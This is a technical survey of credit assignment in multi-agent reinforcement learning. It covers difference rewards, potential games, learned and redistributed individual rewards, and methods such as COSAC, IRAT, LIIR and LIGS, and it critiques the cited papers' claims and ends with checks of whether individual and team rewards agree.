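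Agents trained on T eventually reached the optimum, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents trained on the difference reward. In a version where only one night had any value, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference-reward agents. Since both rewards are factored, this gap is evidence that learnability matters. Wolpert and colleagues estimate that the difference reward was about 11 times as learnable as T. It also took less computation, because an agent only needed to know the attendance on its own night.

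The average-action form did best in a second task, where Tumer and Wolpert had agents select the subset of faulty measuring devices whose errors best cancelled out. Each agent decided whether to include one device. In runs of only 200 steps, agents trained on T had difficulty learning. Agents trained on the average-action reward beat a greedy search, and with 1,000 devices their result was up to twenty times better. With the fixed-default reward, results improved with the number of devices only about as fast as they did with random selection.

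### When several agents have to act together

Since difference rewards are factored, they preserve poor equilibria as well as good ones. They also don't help agents discover how to do tasks that need several of them at once. Suppose three robots must push a box together to earn a team reward of 10, and the default action is to stand still. If only one or two push, T is zero with or without each robot's push, so every difference reward is zero. Each robot receives 10 only when all three push. If each pushes 10% of the time early in training, a robot that pushes has a 1% chance of a reward, the same as under T. The Go/Wait game also has this problem, since an agent that Goes alone receives no more than one that Waits.

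Difference rewards therefore address credit assignment but not the rarity of the team reward. To encourage the first robot to approach the box, the designer still needs a reward that is not factored, such as a bonus for approaching.

### Potential games

Difference rewards are one way to create a potential game, in which a single function P of the joint action tracks every agent's gain from a unilateral change:

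R_i(a) − R_i(a′_i, a_−i) = P(a) − P(a′_i, a_−i)

This P is different from the potential in potential-based shaping, which is a function of the state. The equation above defines an exact potential game. It requires the change in an agent's reward to equal the change in P, which is stricter than an ordinal potential's requirement that the two changes have the same sign.

When the agents train on T or on difference rewards, P is T. In other potential games, agents that increase P can move away from the team optimum. The three robots with equal shares are an example. Their P is the sum of what each robot would receive on arrival if they arrived one by one. With all three at X, P is 10 + 5 + 3.33 = 18.33. With one of them at Y, it is 10 + 5 + 3 = 18. P is therefore highest when all the robots are at X, even though T is lower there than with one robot at Y.

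In a one-step game, adding any reward for an agent's own action to T also creates a potential game. If agent i trains on R_i = T(a) + λg_i(a_i), then

P(a) = T(a) + λ[g_1(a_1) + … + g_N(a_N)]

because a change by agent i affects only T and its own term g_i. The bonuses in the passing example have this form. With a bonus of 25 for staying, P is 29 when A keeps the ball and B stays, but only 10 at the team optimum. As in any finite potential game, learning is sure to settle if the players improve one at a time, but here it settles at the wrong outcome.

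### Does this carry over to longer tasks?

A Markov potential game extends the idea to tasks with many steps. The potential is now a function of the joint policy, and it must match every agent's change in expected return from every state. Garrido-Merchán gives two sufficient conditions, which he says cover most cases. One is a common reward. The other is a common reward plus a term g_i(s, a_i) that depends on the state and the agent's own action. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives conditions that also restrict how the state changes:

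- Each state's one-step game is a potential game, and the transitions preserve the agreement between the agents' incentives across states.
- The rewards are separable, and the next state does not depend on the current one.
- Each state's one-step game is a potential game, and the agents' actions don't affect the transitions.

The restriction on transitions is necessary. Suppose two agents each choose left or right at a junction. They move to state M if they choose the same side and to state N otherwise. The team reward is the same everywhere. Agent 1 receives a bonus of 1 in M, and agent 2 receives a bonus of 1 in N. Each bonus depends only on the state, so these rewards satisfy Garrido-Merchán's second condition.

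But agent 1 always does better by matching agent 2's choice, and agent 2 always does better by avoiding a match. Whatever they choose, one of them gains by switching, so they can cycle forever. No potential can exist, because it would have to rise with every switch and still return to its original value after a full cycle. This agrees with a theorem in Ding's thesis that every finite Markov potential game has a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, since the junction game has none. The condition fails because a teammate's action can change the state, which in turn can change an agent's bonus.

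Ding's condition about separable rewards needs care for the same reason. Consider a repeated junction game in which the agents choose again at every step and their latest choices alone determine the next state. If "separable" only means that each agent's reward is a term for the state plus a term for the actions, this game meets the condition, but whatever the agents choose, one of them can gain by switching.

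T plus an individual term creates a potential game if no agent can affect its teammates' individual returns. The potential is then J_T plus λ times the sum of the expected individual returns. Ding's condition that actions don't affect transitions ensures this when policies depend only on the state. But in most team tasks, the agents' actions change the state.

Longer tasks cause a similar problem for difference rewards. Suppose the team earns 10 at the next step if an agent leaves a valve closed, whatever the agent does next. If the agent opens the valve, the team earns 9 if the agent then holds back the flow and 0 if it takes the default action of standing idle. A difference reward calculated separately at each step gives the agent 10 − 10 = 0 for leaving the valve closed, but 9 − 0 = 9 for opening it and then holding back the flow. The agent therefore earns more by creating a problem and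 solving it, even though the team earns less. The subtracted term no longer cancels when the agent's choices are compared, because it depends on the state, which the agent changed earlier.

Comparing whole episodes fixes this. If the agent had stood idle throughout, the valve would have stayed closed and the team would have earned 10. The agent now receives 0 for leaving the valve closed and −1 for opening it.

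Wolpert and colleagues define the comparison using an agent's effect set, which is everything the agent influences at any later time. Replacing the whole effect set with fixed values makes the difference reward factored. The designer doesn't need to simulate how the episode would have gone without the agent, but does need to know what belongs in the effect set. In the bar problem, they approximated it by the agent's own choices of night, since the agents affected each other only slightly, but the same approximation would leave out the valve.

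### Splitting the reward over agents and time

Some methods learn to divide the team reward among agents and across time steps, which can turn one reward at the end of an episode into useful feedback at every step. If each agent trains on its own share, its best policy can differ from the best one for the team. Dividing the reward doesn't change the agents' incentives if they all train on the undiscounted total.

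Suppose a robot can carry a load alone for a team reward of 10, or accept a teammate's help for a team reward of 12. The method gives a robot all the credit if it works alone and otherwise splits the credit equally. The robot then gets 10 if it works alone and 6 if it accepts help, so it gets more by refusing, even though the team gets less.

Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called TAR² and claim that it avoids this problem. A neural network learns to give agent i, at step t, the reward

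r_i,t = w′_i,t × w_t × T_episode

where T_episode is the team reward for the whole episode, w_t is the fraction that belongs to step t, and w′_i,t is agent i's fraction of that step's reward. The fractions w_t add up to 1 over the episode, and at every step the agents' fractions also add up to 1. The method adds these rewards to the original team reward.

The proof treats r_i,t as potential-based shaping without discounting, where the potential at each step is the total credit that agent i has received so far. But this potential depends on the reward for the whole episode, including steps that haven't happened yet, and not just on the state. At the end of the episode, it equals the agent's full share of the team reward instead of zero. The added rewards therefore don't cancel, and an agent can increase their total by changing its policy.

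In the load-carrying example, the robot would receive 10 + 10 = 20 for working alone and 12 + 6 = 18 for accepting help, so the team optimum is no longer an equilibrium. The guarantee would hold if each agent's total share of the credit were a constant, such as 1/N, because the agent's return would then be a fixed multiple of the team's. But a constant share can't reflect what each agent did.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that an agent's policy updates keep the same direction as under the original reward. Their derivation scales each episode's reward by the agent's share of it. When the share varies between episodes, the scaling can change which behaviour looks better, as it does for the load-carrying robot.

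The reported results for TAR² are for one simulated battle between five trained soldiers and six enemies. When the team reward came only at the end of each episode, the soldiers learned better with TAR² than with the other redistribution methods tested, but not as well as with the simulator's hand-designed rewards. This is some evidence that redistribution speeds up learning, but it doesn't support the claim about optimal policies.

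### Credit in a team of language models

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, extend the average-action difference reward to agents that act one after another and see what the earlier agents did. An agent can then affect the team reward both directly and by influencing the agents after it. Agent k's credit is

E[T | a_1, …, a_k] − E[T | a_1, …, a_(k−1)]

which is the expected team reward once agent k has acted, minus the expected team reward just before it acted. The second term doesn't depend on agent k's action, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

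To estimate this credit, COSAC collects a batch of attempts and fits a regression that predicts the team reward from the agents' actions. It then samples how the later agents would respond to an agent's actual action and to alternatives, and scores the results with the regression. This takes extra computation but no extra evaluations of the team reward.

In one experiment, four small language models answered multiple-choice science questions in turn, and each saw the earlier models' reasoning. In one example, the question was which material would spread out to fill a larger container. The correct answer was A, air. The models answered A, D, D and A, for a team reward of 0.5. MA-GRPO, which gives every agent the same learning signal, gave each model −0.016. COSAC gave them +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138, so the two correct answers received positive credit and the two wrong answers received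 negative credit.

Deshmukh and colleagues compared several team rewards. The individual-correctness reward is the fraction of models that answer correctly. The consensus reward is the same fraction if the correct answer is the most common one, and zero otherwise. A blend gives weight α to individual correctness and 1 − α to consensus. In each case, all the models share one reward, and COSAC computes each model's credit from it. The table shows the two unblended rewards when A is correct.

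| Answers | Individual correctness | Correct consensus |
|---|---|---|
| **A, A, A, A** | 1 | 1 |
| **A, A, B, C** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **A, A, B, B** | 0.5 | 0.5 or 0, depending on the tie-break |
| **A, B, C, C** | 0.25 | 0 |
| **B, B, B, B** | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards reach their maximum of 1 only when all four models are correct, so every blend has the same optimum. But individual correctness doesn't depend on which wrong answer a model gives. From the second row to the third, the last model's answer changes from C to B. Individual correctness stays the same, but the consensus reward can fall to zero because the wrong answers now match.

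The rewards also have different equilibria. If all four models always answer B, one that switches to the correct answer, A, gains nothing under the consensus reward, because B is still the most common answer. The team is stuck at a poor equilibrium, as when one robot pushes the box alone. The same switch earns 0.25 under individual correctness, and any blend with a positive α also rewards it.

The results below are averages over ten questions. The first two result columns give the average reward over all of training, and the last two give the reward at the end.

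| α | MA-GRPO, average | COSAC, average | MA-GRPO, final | COSAC, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (consensus)** | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| **0.5** | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| **1 (individual)** | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC had the higher average at every α, and its lead was largest where consensus counted toward the reward. At α = 1, MA-GRPO ended slightly higher, but the difference is within the margin of error. We can't use the rows to judge which team reward works best, because each run's score uses the reward it trained on. The individual-correctness reward is never lower than the consensus reward for the same answers, so identical behaviour would score at least as well at α = 1 as at α = 0. A fair comparison would score all the trained teams on the same reward.

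The basic regression assumes that the team reward is a sum of separate effects, one for each agent, but the consensus reward isn't. Deshmukh and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which two agents earned 1 if their numbers were both odd or both even and −1 otherwise. Adding terms for pairs of actions cut the error in the second agent's credit from 1.742 to 0.643. The number of such terms grows quickly as each one combines the actions of more agents.

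COSAC performed better relative to MA-GRPO in larger teams. In simulated choice problems with a shared reward, COSAC's average shortfall from the best possible reward was 0.125 with two agents, slightly worse than MA-GRPO's 0.116. With ten agents, COSAC's shortfall was 0.102, compared with 0.125 for MA-GRPO.

In a programming experiment, four language models planned, wrote, reviewed and finalised code, and the team reward was the fraction of tests the final program passed. COSAC's average reward over training was 0.948, compared with 0.867 for MA-GRPO (p = 0.051). But a single task, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81% of the improvement, and in 22 of the 30 paired runs both methods finished with the same reward.

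## Training with both rewards: methods and experiments

Difference rewards don't help agents discover tasks that need several agents at once, so a designer may still want a hand-written individual reward, even one that partly conflicts with T. Some training methods use this reward to collect useful experience but don't train each agent's final policy on it. Others learn the individual rewards and adjust them to increase the team return.

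### A separate policy for each reward

Individual Reward Assisted Team Policy Learning (IRAT), which Wang and colleagues published in 2022, gives each agent two policies. The individual policy π_i learns from r_i alone and chooses the agent's actions during training. The team policy π̂_i learns from T alone, using the experience that the individual policies collect. After training, the agent follows its team policy. IRAT never adds the two rewards, so it has no weight λ to tune.

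If nothing linked the two policies, the individual policies would keep collecting experience that suits r_i, which might never include a success for the team. IRAT links them through clipping and two penalties. The clipping depends on the ratio

σ_i = π_i(a_i | h_i) / π̂_i(a_i | h_i)

where h_i is the agent's history. The ratio shows how much more likely an action is under the individual policy than under the team policy. For each update of the individual policy, IRAT has two candidate steps: the ordinary one, and one that shrinks to nothing when σ_i is outside the range from 1 − ξ to 1 + ξ. The aim is to take the larger step when it brings the two policies together and the smaller one when it moves them apart. In one task ξ falls from 3 to 0.5 during training, so the upper limit on the ratio falls from 4 to 1.5.

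The penalties use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical:

individual policy: maximise the gain in r_i − α KL(π̂_i, π_i)

team policy: maximise the gain in T − β KL(π_i, π̂_i)

In the same task, β falls from 1 to 0 while α rises from 0 to 1. Early in training, β pulls the team policy towards the individual policy, so the team policy learns basic skills while team rewards are still rare. Later, α pulls the individual policy towards the team policy, so the agents collect experience more relevant to the team's goal.

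The Go/Wait game shows why the second pull matters. The individual reward is −3 if both agents Go, so without a penalty, an agent whose teammate always Goes would learn to Wait. Now suppose that both team policies always Go and α is 1. If the individual policy Goes with probability p, its KL penalty is −ln p, and it maximises −3p + ln p, which gives p = 1/3. Each agent therefore still Goes in at least a third of the training games. Going is worth at least 3.3 to the teammate's team policy and Waiting is worth 0, so both team policies continue to Go. (This calculation ignores the clipping.)

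Wang and colleagues claim that IRAT doesn't deviate from the original team objective. That is true of the team policy's objective once β reaches zero. In one of their tasks, however, β fell only to 0.5, so the individual policy was still influencing the team policy when training ended.

A less obvious problem is that each team policy learns from games in which its teammates followed their individual policies. In the passing example, if A's individual policy passes less than about 41% of the time, B's team policy learns to stay, even if A's team policy always passes. A larger α should reduce this mismatch, but a finite penalty doesn't remove it.

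### Telling conflict apart from rare rewards

Wang and colleagues compared IRAT with six other ways of training:

- **Team reward only.** The agents train on T.
- **Individual reward only.** Each agent trains on r_i.
- **Summed rewards.** Each agent trains on T + r_i.
- **Transfer.** The agents train on r_i first and switch to T partway through.
- **Multi-critic.** Separate critics evaluate the two rewards, and the policy learns from the sum of their judgements.
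- **PCGrad.** When the updates for the two rewards point in conflicting directions, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each.

Summed rewards and multi-critic training can prevent agents from reaching the team optimum, because the agents optimize the total of both rewards. Transfer ends by training agents on the right objective, the team reward, but they can lose their earlier skills before they earn any of it. PCGrad can detect a conflict only when both rewards produce an update, so it can't detect one while the team reward stays at 0.

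The two single-reward methods help identify why agents fail. Agents trained only on T have no conflicting reward, so if they fail, the reward is probably rare or the task is hard to learn. If agents trained only on r_i improve at the task and then get worse, the two rewards probably conflict.

| Task | Team reward only | Individual reward only | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predator–Prey** | Hardly learned | Good, but not the best | Rare team reward |
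| **Spread** | Learned nothing useful | Found one of two landmarks | Rare team reward and conflict |
| **Attack** | Learned nothing useful | Succeeded less often later in training | Rare team reward and conflict |
| **Multiwalker** | Fair | Better | Difficult movement |
| **Football** | Equal best, but slow | Improved, then got worse | Conflict |

IRAT had the highest team reward in the first four tasks and shared the highest final score in football.

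In Predator–Prey, predators have to touch a prey together, and they receive individual rewards for approaching and touching it. Methods that earned more individual reward also earned more team reward, so the two rewards conflicted little. But agents trained on the sum of both rewards did worse than agents trained on individual rewards alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to distance penalties cancelling out team rewards. When they replaced the penalty with a positive reward of 1/(0.05 + distance), every method they compared with IRAT improved, except the one that used only the team reward.

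This doesn't show that the reward's sign was the problem. Every episode lasts 25 steps, so adding a constant to each step's reward would make it positive without changing which policy is best. The new formula also changes the reward's size. At zero distance, the reward reaches 20 per step, as much as the team earns for a capture.

In Spread, four agents look for two landmarks, and at least two agents have to reach a landmark together to discover it. The team gets a reward of 10 for each discovery. Each agent is penalized for its distance from the nearest undiscovered landmark, so when agents discover the landmark beside them, they are suddenly penalized for their distance from the other one. Wang and colleagues say that this makes the agents stay where they are. Of the methods they compared with IRAT, team reward only and transfer learned nothing useful, and the rest stopped at a team reward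 of 10.

The new penalty gives an agent a reason to avoid the first discovery. It is a weaker explanation for why agents stop afterwards, since moving towards the second landmark would reduce the penalty. The difficulty of getting two agents to the second landmark together may also contribute. IRAT's agents earned a higher team reward and, late in training, less individual reward, which suggests they had learned to accept the penalty.

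Attack has the clearest conflict. Three agents of size 0.1 must reach a landmark of size 0.02 at the same time, which earns the team 20 and ends the episode. Each agent's individual reward includes a penalty for its distance from the landmark and a penalty of 1 for a collision. Since the landmark is smaller than an agent, the three can't all reach it without colliding. The individual reward is useful while the agents are far away, but it discourages the last step. Agents trained on it alone succeeded less often as training continued. Multi-critic and PCGrad agents did about as well at first, then declined too.

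The team optimum may still be an equilibrium when the agents train on T + r_i. An agent that collides with both teammates loses 2 per step, but the team loses 20 if that agent stays away. Avoiding the collisions is therefore worthwhile only if the agents would overlap for more than ten steps. With a shorter overlap, a weight of 1 is below the largest safe weight, λ_max, and the poor results for the sum are more likely due to a learning failure.

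The same estimate may not apply to multi-critic training. The experiments normalised rewards, and if each critic's reward has its own scale, the effective weight can differ from 1.

In Multiwalker, by contrast, the team reward is frequent. Two simulated robots carry a package, and the team earns reward as the package moves forward. Agents trained on the team reward alone learned to carry it to some extent, but those trained on individual rewards for standing and moving forward did better. An individual reward can therefore help even when the team reward is frequent, in this case because walking is hard to learn.

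### The football experiment

In the football task, four learning players and a scripted goalkeeper attack a scripted team in one half of the pitch. The team earns a reward of 1 for a goal, and a player earns 0.4 for a successful pass and 0.16 for a shot from a good position. Wang and colleagues trained each method four times for 50 million steps.

IRAT averaged six goals per game within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million to do as well. Training on T alone matched IRAT's score only near the end, so the rarity of goals slowed learning here but didn't prevent it.

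Agents trained on individual rewards scored more goals than the team-reward agents at first, but their score fell after about 15 million steps. Transfer agents trained on individual rewards for the first 20 million steps, and their score began to rise again when they switched to the team reward. This is good evidence that the two rewards conflict, because changing only the reward reversed the trend.

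Agents trained on the sum of both rewards, or with a separate critic for each, improved quickly but ended up performing worse than agents trained on the team reward alone. The rarity of the team reward can't explain this, since the agents trained on it alone also received it rarely and had no individual rewards to help them learn.

The passing reward is one possible source of the conflict. With the discount factor of 0.993 that Wang and colleagues used, delaying a guaranteed goal by ten steps lowers its discounted value by about 0.07. If the delay allows a player to complete a pass, that player gains 0.4. Any weight above 0.17 on that gain would therefore make the delay worthwhile, and the summed reward uses a weight of 1.

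But none of the methods produced agents that passed much. The agents all learned to dribble into the penalty area and shoot, which was enough to beat the scripted opponents. So although the passing reward creates an incentive to delay, it probably wasn't the main reason for the lower scores. Wang and colleagues don't identify which individual reward was mainly responsible.

They also removed parts of IRAT to see which mattered. Without either KL penalty, the individual policy gradually drifted back to what it would have learned from r_i alone, and the team policy then received less useful experience. The penalty that pulls the individual policy towards the team policy prevented this. Clipping the individual policy made learning faster. However, they ran these tests only in Predator–Prey, where the rewards largely agree, so the tests don't show which part of IRAT handles the conflict in Attack.

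IRAT also has its own settings to tune. The final value of α was 1 in Multiwalker and 0.005 in football, and ξ increased during training in Multiwalker instead of decreasing.

The exploration scaffolds of 2024 also give each agent a second policy. MAGIC (2026) instead uses a weighted sum, as earlier methods did, and other recent methods use a language model to write the reward.

### Learning the individual rewards

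*LIIR*, published in 2019, doesn't need a designer to write the individual rewards. It extends a single-agent method from *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*.

In the team version, each agent i has policy parameters θ_i and reward parameters η_i. The optimisation has two levels:

lower level: θ_i′ = θ_i + a × (gradient of the expected return from T + λr_i with respect to θ_i)

upper level: change η_i to increase J_T(θ_1′, …, θ_N′)

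Here a is the size of the policy step. A "proxy critic" for each agent estimates the return from T + λr_i, and another critic estimates the team return. The upper level uses the chain rule:

∂J_T/∂η_i = (∂J_T/∂θ_i′) × (∂θ_i′/∂η_i)

The first factor is how a small policy change affects the team return. The second is how a different individual reward would have changed the policy update. If making an action more likely would raise the team return, the algorithm increases the agent's reward for that action.

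*LIIR* concludes that its objective is consistent with the original team problem, and Amato similarly writes that the learned rewards redistribute credit without changing what the method optimises. Both claims are true of the upper level, but the agents themselves train on T + λr_i, and nothing in the method ensures that r_i satisfies λG ≤ L when training ends.

The passing example shows how the method can go wrong. If A rarely passes, B does better by staying. At the next update, making B stay more often increases the team return, so the algorithm raises B's reward for staying. A then has less reason to pass, which makes staying look even better. Each step makes the outcome worth 4 more attractive to the players, although they could earn 10 by changing together.

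If λr_i for staying exceeded 20, it would rule out the team optimum. This is unlikely, because with the weight of 0.01 used in the experiments, the learned reward would have to exceed 2,000. The more realistic risk is that the learned reward leads the players to the worse equilibrium while the better one still exists.

The reward update can also stop before it has corrected a bad individual reward. When no small change to a policy affects the team return, the first factor in the chain rule is zero, so the individual reward doesn't change. If that reward favours leaving the team optimum, the agents may start to leave before the upper level adjusts the reward. Choosing rewards by their effect on the next policy update therefore doesn't ensure that the team optimum is an equilibrium when training ends.

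The experiments used four StarCraft battles, two with identical soldiers (three or eight on each side) and two with mixed armies of five or eight units. *LIIR* did better than independent learners, methods with central critics and QMIX, which combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team. The learned rewards also made some sense, as they were generally low for attacking when a soldier had lost more than half of its health.

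In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, one reviewer points out that many of the learned reward curves overlap, even though the method is supposed to give agents different rewards so that they learn different behaviour. The reviewers praised the results but considered the novelty limited and wanted tests in more domains.

Amato wrote in 2024 that newer methods often outperform *LIIR*. One newer method, *AIIR-MIX* (2023), replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that combines the team and individual rewards differently as the situation changes. *AIIR-MIX* reported better results than several strong methods in StarCraft.

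*Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds rules based on human knowledge. Under one rule, a soldier should move when its health is below 15 or it has no attack available. The individual reward is the negative of the distance between the agent's preferences and those in the rules, so it is highest when the two match.

The method then multiplies the average of these rewards by a weight and adds the result to T. Wu and colleagues report that it learns faster and better than *LIIR* and four other methods in StarCraft and in a food-gathering game. But the rules can mislead agents as easily as any other individual reward. If a wounded soldier has to keep attacking for the team to win, the rule about low health discourages it from doing so.

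### Learned rewards that cancel

Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2021), in *LIGS*, trained an additional learner, the Generator, to decide when to give the agents extra reward. All the agents receive the same extra reward:

F_t = θ_t − θ_(t−1)/γ

where θ_t is a value the Generator chooses at step t. As in potential-based shaping, these rewards cancel over an episode. Their discounted total is zero if the last θ is zero, whatever the Generator chooses before then.

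The Generator also learns when to switch the extra reward on and off, and it receives a penalty each time it switches the reward on. In the experiments it had only one value to choose, so it controlled the reward's timing but not its size. If θ is 1 while the reward is on and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.99, the agents receive 1 when the reward switches on, lose about 0.01 on each further step, and lose about 1.01 when it switches off. As with potentials, the guarantee fails if an episode ends before the last deduction.

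Mguni and colleagues prove that the highest achievable return is the same with and without the Generator. They also state that the agents' policies at any equilibrium of the game between the agents and the Generator solve the original team problem. This claim is too strong if "solve" means reaching the team optimum, because rewards that cancel also preserve bad equilibria, such as both agents Waiting in the Go/Wait game. If the Generator also gains nothing by switching on, that outcome is an equilibrium of the game that includes the Generator, with a team reward of 0.

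Any benefit must therefore come from helping the agents find a better equilibrium. In one experiment, agents had to collect an apple together and received a penalty if only some of them tried. The Generator learned to add rewards only when both agents were within two cells of the apple, which encouraged them to arrive at the same time. LIGS also had higher win rates than its competitors on five StarCraft maps, most of them very hard. *LIIR*'s win rate on these maps was negligible, but each result comes from only three training runs.

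### Different priorities for each agent

*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) applies the idea of learning from the next update to tasks where the team has several objectives, such as performing well and saving energy. The designer chooses fixed weights ω_team for these objectives. In the paper's method, MIRL, each agent learns its own weights ω_i, which add up to 1.

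MIRL first estimates each agent's contribution to each objective, using a critic and the average-action form of the difference reward. It then trains the agent's policy on these contributions, weighted by ω_i. The updated agents collect new experience, and MIRL evaluates their contributions with ω_team. It differentiates this result through the policy update to find how ω_i should change. One version learns a single set of weights for each agent, and another, MIRL-D, varies the weights with what the agent has observed.

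This constrains the individual reward more than *LIIR* does, because it can only change the balance between objectives that the team already has. But it can still rule out the team optimum. Suppose two robots must both push a box to earn 10 on the task objective, and pushing uses 1 unit of each robot's energy. A robot that puts weight w on the task and 1 − w on energy gains 10w by pushing and loses 1 − w, so it stops pushing if w falls below 1/11, or about 0.09. This threshold is low, but it would be higher if pushing used more energy or the task reward were smaller.

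Like *LIIR*, MIRL has a short horizon. Xia and Herrmann could have included the effects of earlier updates on the current policy, but their experiments considered only the effect of the latest update.

The experiments use four tasks in which two or three simulated agents move into position or communicate, with energy use as a second objective. The main measure is hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area containing every pair of scores that at least one trained policy matches or beats on both. The table compares MIRL-D with two of the other methods. Like MIRL-D, MO-COMA estimates each agent's contribution to each objective, but it doesn't learn individual weights.

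| Task | PPO with a joint-action critic | MO-COMA | MIRL-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread** | 1,512 | 1,570 | 1,595 |
| **Formation** | 1,975 | 2,179 | 2,196 |
| **Line** | 1,697 | 1,959 | 1,966 |
| **Reference** | 2,413 | 2,567 | 2,587 |

MIRL-D has the highest average in every task, but MO-COMA already achieves most of the improvement over PPO. Learning individual weights adds between 0.4% and 1.6%, and the standard deviations are at least about as large as these gains. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for measuring each agent's contribution than for learning individual preferences.

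### When partly selfish agents earn more

Individual rewards can help the group as well as pose a risk to it. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) found that a group can earn more in total if its members are slightly selfish, even though each agent's own reward is meant to benefit only that agent.

The experiments used Cleanup, a simulated world with a river and an orchard. Waste builds up in the river, and apples grow only if agents clean it. An agent earns 1 for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning, so each agent would prefer to pick apples while others clean.

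Six agents played in three pairs. Each agent trained on a weighted sum of its own reward, its pair's average reward and the average for all six. Radke and colleagues tried 21 combinations of weights and ran training eight times for each. The table gives the average reward per agent per episode for the four combinations they describe in detail.

| Own reward | Pair's average | Average for all six | Result |
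|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| **0.2** | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| **0.2** | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| **0.4** | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

Agents that put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward earned 33% more than agents that shared everything. The gain was 30% if the other 0.8 was on the pair's average. Completely selfish agents had the worst result of all 21 combinations.

The difference came from how the agents divided the work. With full sharing, four agents typically cleaned and two picked just over 700 apples each. With a weight of 0.2 on their own reward, two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 apples each. When the rest of the weight was on the pair's average reward, two of the pairs usually learned to split the work, with one agent cleaning and the other picking.

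The apple counts come from single runs that Radke and colleagues chose to show the most common behaviour. If four agents collect 600 apples each, the average across the whole team is 400 per agent, well above 305.5, so the other runs probably divided the work less well.

This result is consistent with the theory behind keeping rewards aligned. If T is the average reward of all six agents, full sharing means training on T alone, so the team optimum is an equilibrium. The agents didn't find that optimum, but their incentives didn't force four of them to clean. A cleaner that switched to picking would have increased its own reward if the switch raised the team's total.

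Radke and colleagues suggest that credit assignment was the problem. With full sharing, an agent receives 1/6 for each apple, whoever picks it, so a cleaner receives as much as a picker, and an agent that picks gets only a weak signal that it has helped. With weights of 0.2 on its own reward and 0.8 on the team's, an agent receives 0.2 + 0.8/6, or 0.33, for an apple it picks and 0.13 for an apple another agent picks. The signal for picking is twice as strong, but an agent still benefits from cleaning because it receives part of the other agents' rewards.

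Apart from a constant factor, these agents trained on T + 0.25r_i, in the notation used for the largest safe weight. The results suggest that an individual-reward weight of 0.25 was small enough to keep a good division of work attractive and large enough to help the agents find it. At much larger weights, the agents stopped cleaning.

Selfishness doesn't help in every game. Radke and colleagues also trained 25 agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best outcome is for everyone to cooperate and the agents don't need to take different roles. Agents that fully shared their rewards learned to cooperate with everyone, so selfishness could not improve the outcome. Slightly selfish agents still cooperated when doing so reduced their own reward only a little, but they cooperated less often as that reduction grew.

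The 33% gain therefore comes from one environment, where agents had to work out their own contributions from a shared reward. Radke and colleagues didn't test whether difference rewards, or a critic that estimates each agent's contribution, would have produced the same division of work without making the agents selfish. Xia and Herrmann's results make this plausible, since estimating each agent's contribution increased hypervolume by 4% to 15% while all agents kept the same objective.

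## How to check that two reward designs agree

A designer who has written an individual reward can check it against the team reward in six ways, ordered here from least to most work. The early checks can sometimes settle the question before any training, but the later ones are closer to what the agents will actually do.

| Check | What it needs | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
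| **Form** | The formula for r_i, or recorded episodes | No weight can change the equilibria | Rewards that are harmless only in this task |
| **Size** | A limit on r_i and the discount factor | A limit on what one agent's change can cost the team | Large rewards that are harmless |
| **Sampled changes** | A simulator and some trained policies | The two rewards conflict somewhere | Rare conflicts |
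| **Known good policy** | One good joint policy and a training run for each agent | An agent has a reason to leave that policy | Departures that training doesn't find |
| **Exact solution** | A small model of the task | The largest safe weight in the model | Anything the model leaves out |
| **Training runs** | Several full training runs | How the added reward affected those runs | Why it did so |

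### Form: is the reward a potential difference?

Potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria at any weight, so a designer should first check whether r_i has that form. In the discounted sum of shaping rewards along a path, all terms cancel except those for the first and last states. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) use this in *Calculus on MDPs* as a test that doesn't require knowing the potential. To pass, r_i must have the same discounted total along any two paths with the same first state, last state and number of steps. The lengths must match because each extra step discounts the last state's potential once more.

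A bonus of 1 for each step towards a goal fails this test. A robot that steps towards the goal and then back earns 1, while one that stands still for two steps earns 0, although both start and finish in the same cell.

Comparing two-step paths that separate and then meet again is often enough. If all such pairs agree, r_i is a potential difference, provided that any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves to a common state. This condition holds wherever the agents can undo every move in one step, because both paths can return to the start. One-way moves, such as the one that ends an episode, can violate it, and the designer then has to compare longer paths.

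Every reward passes the test if no two paths lead to the same state. This happens, for example, when the state includes a full record of the episode. A designer can fix this by sending all episodes to one shared end state with a potential of zero and no further rewards. Every complete episode from the same starting state must then have the same discounted total of individual rewards, which the designer can check from ordinary training logs.

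In the Go/Wait game, agent 1's total is −3 if both agents Go, 2 if it Goes alone and 0 if it Waits. These totals differ, so the reward isn't a potential difference.

When a reward fails, the designer can measure by how much. This means choosing the potential Φ that minimises the sum of

[r_i − (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))]²

over the recorded moves, and then looking at what is left. Jenner and colleagues prove that in a finite task this splits the reward into a potential part and a remainder in exactly one way. In the Go/Wait game, the best potential adds −0.25 to all four outcomes and leaves remainders of −2.75, 2.25, 0.25 and 0.25. The potential part accounts for only about 2% of the sum of squares, so almost all of this reward can affect incentives.

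The potential part doesn't affect incentives, so only the remainder matters in the later checks. But a potential fitted to recorded moves can't account for a bonus that the agents haven't collected yet but may later learn to collect.

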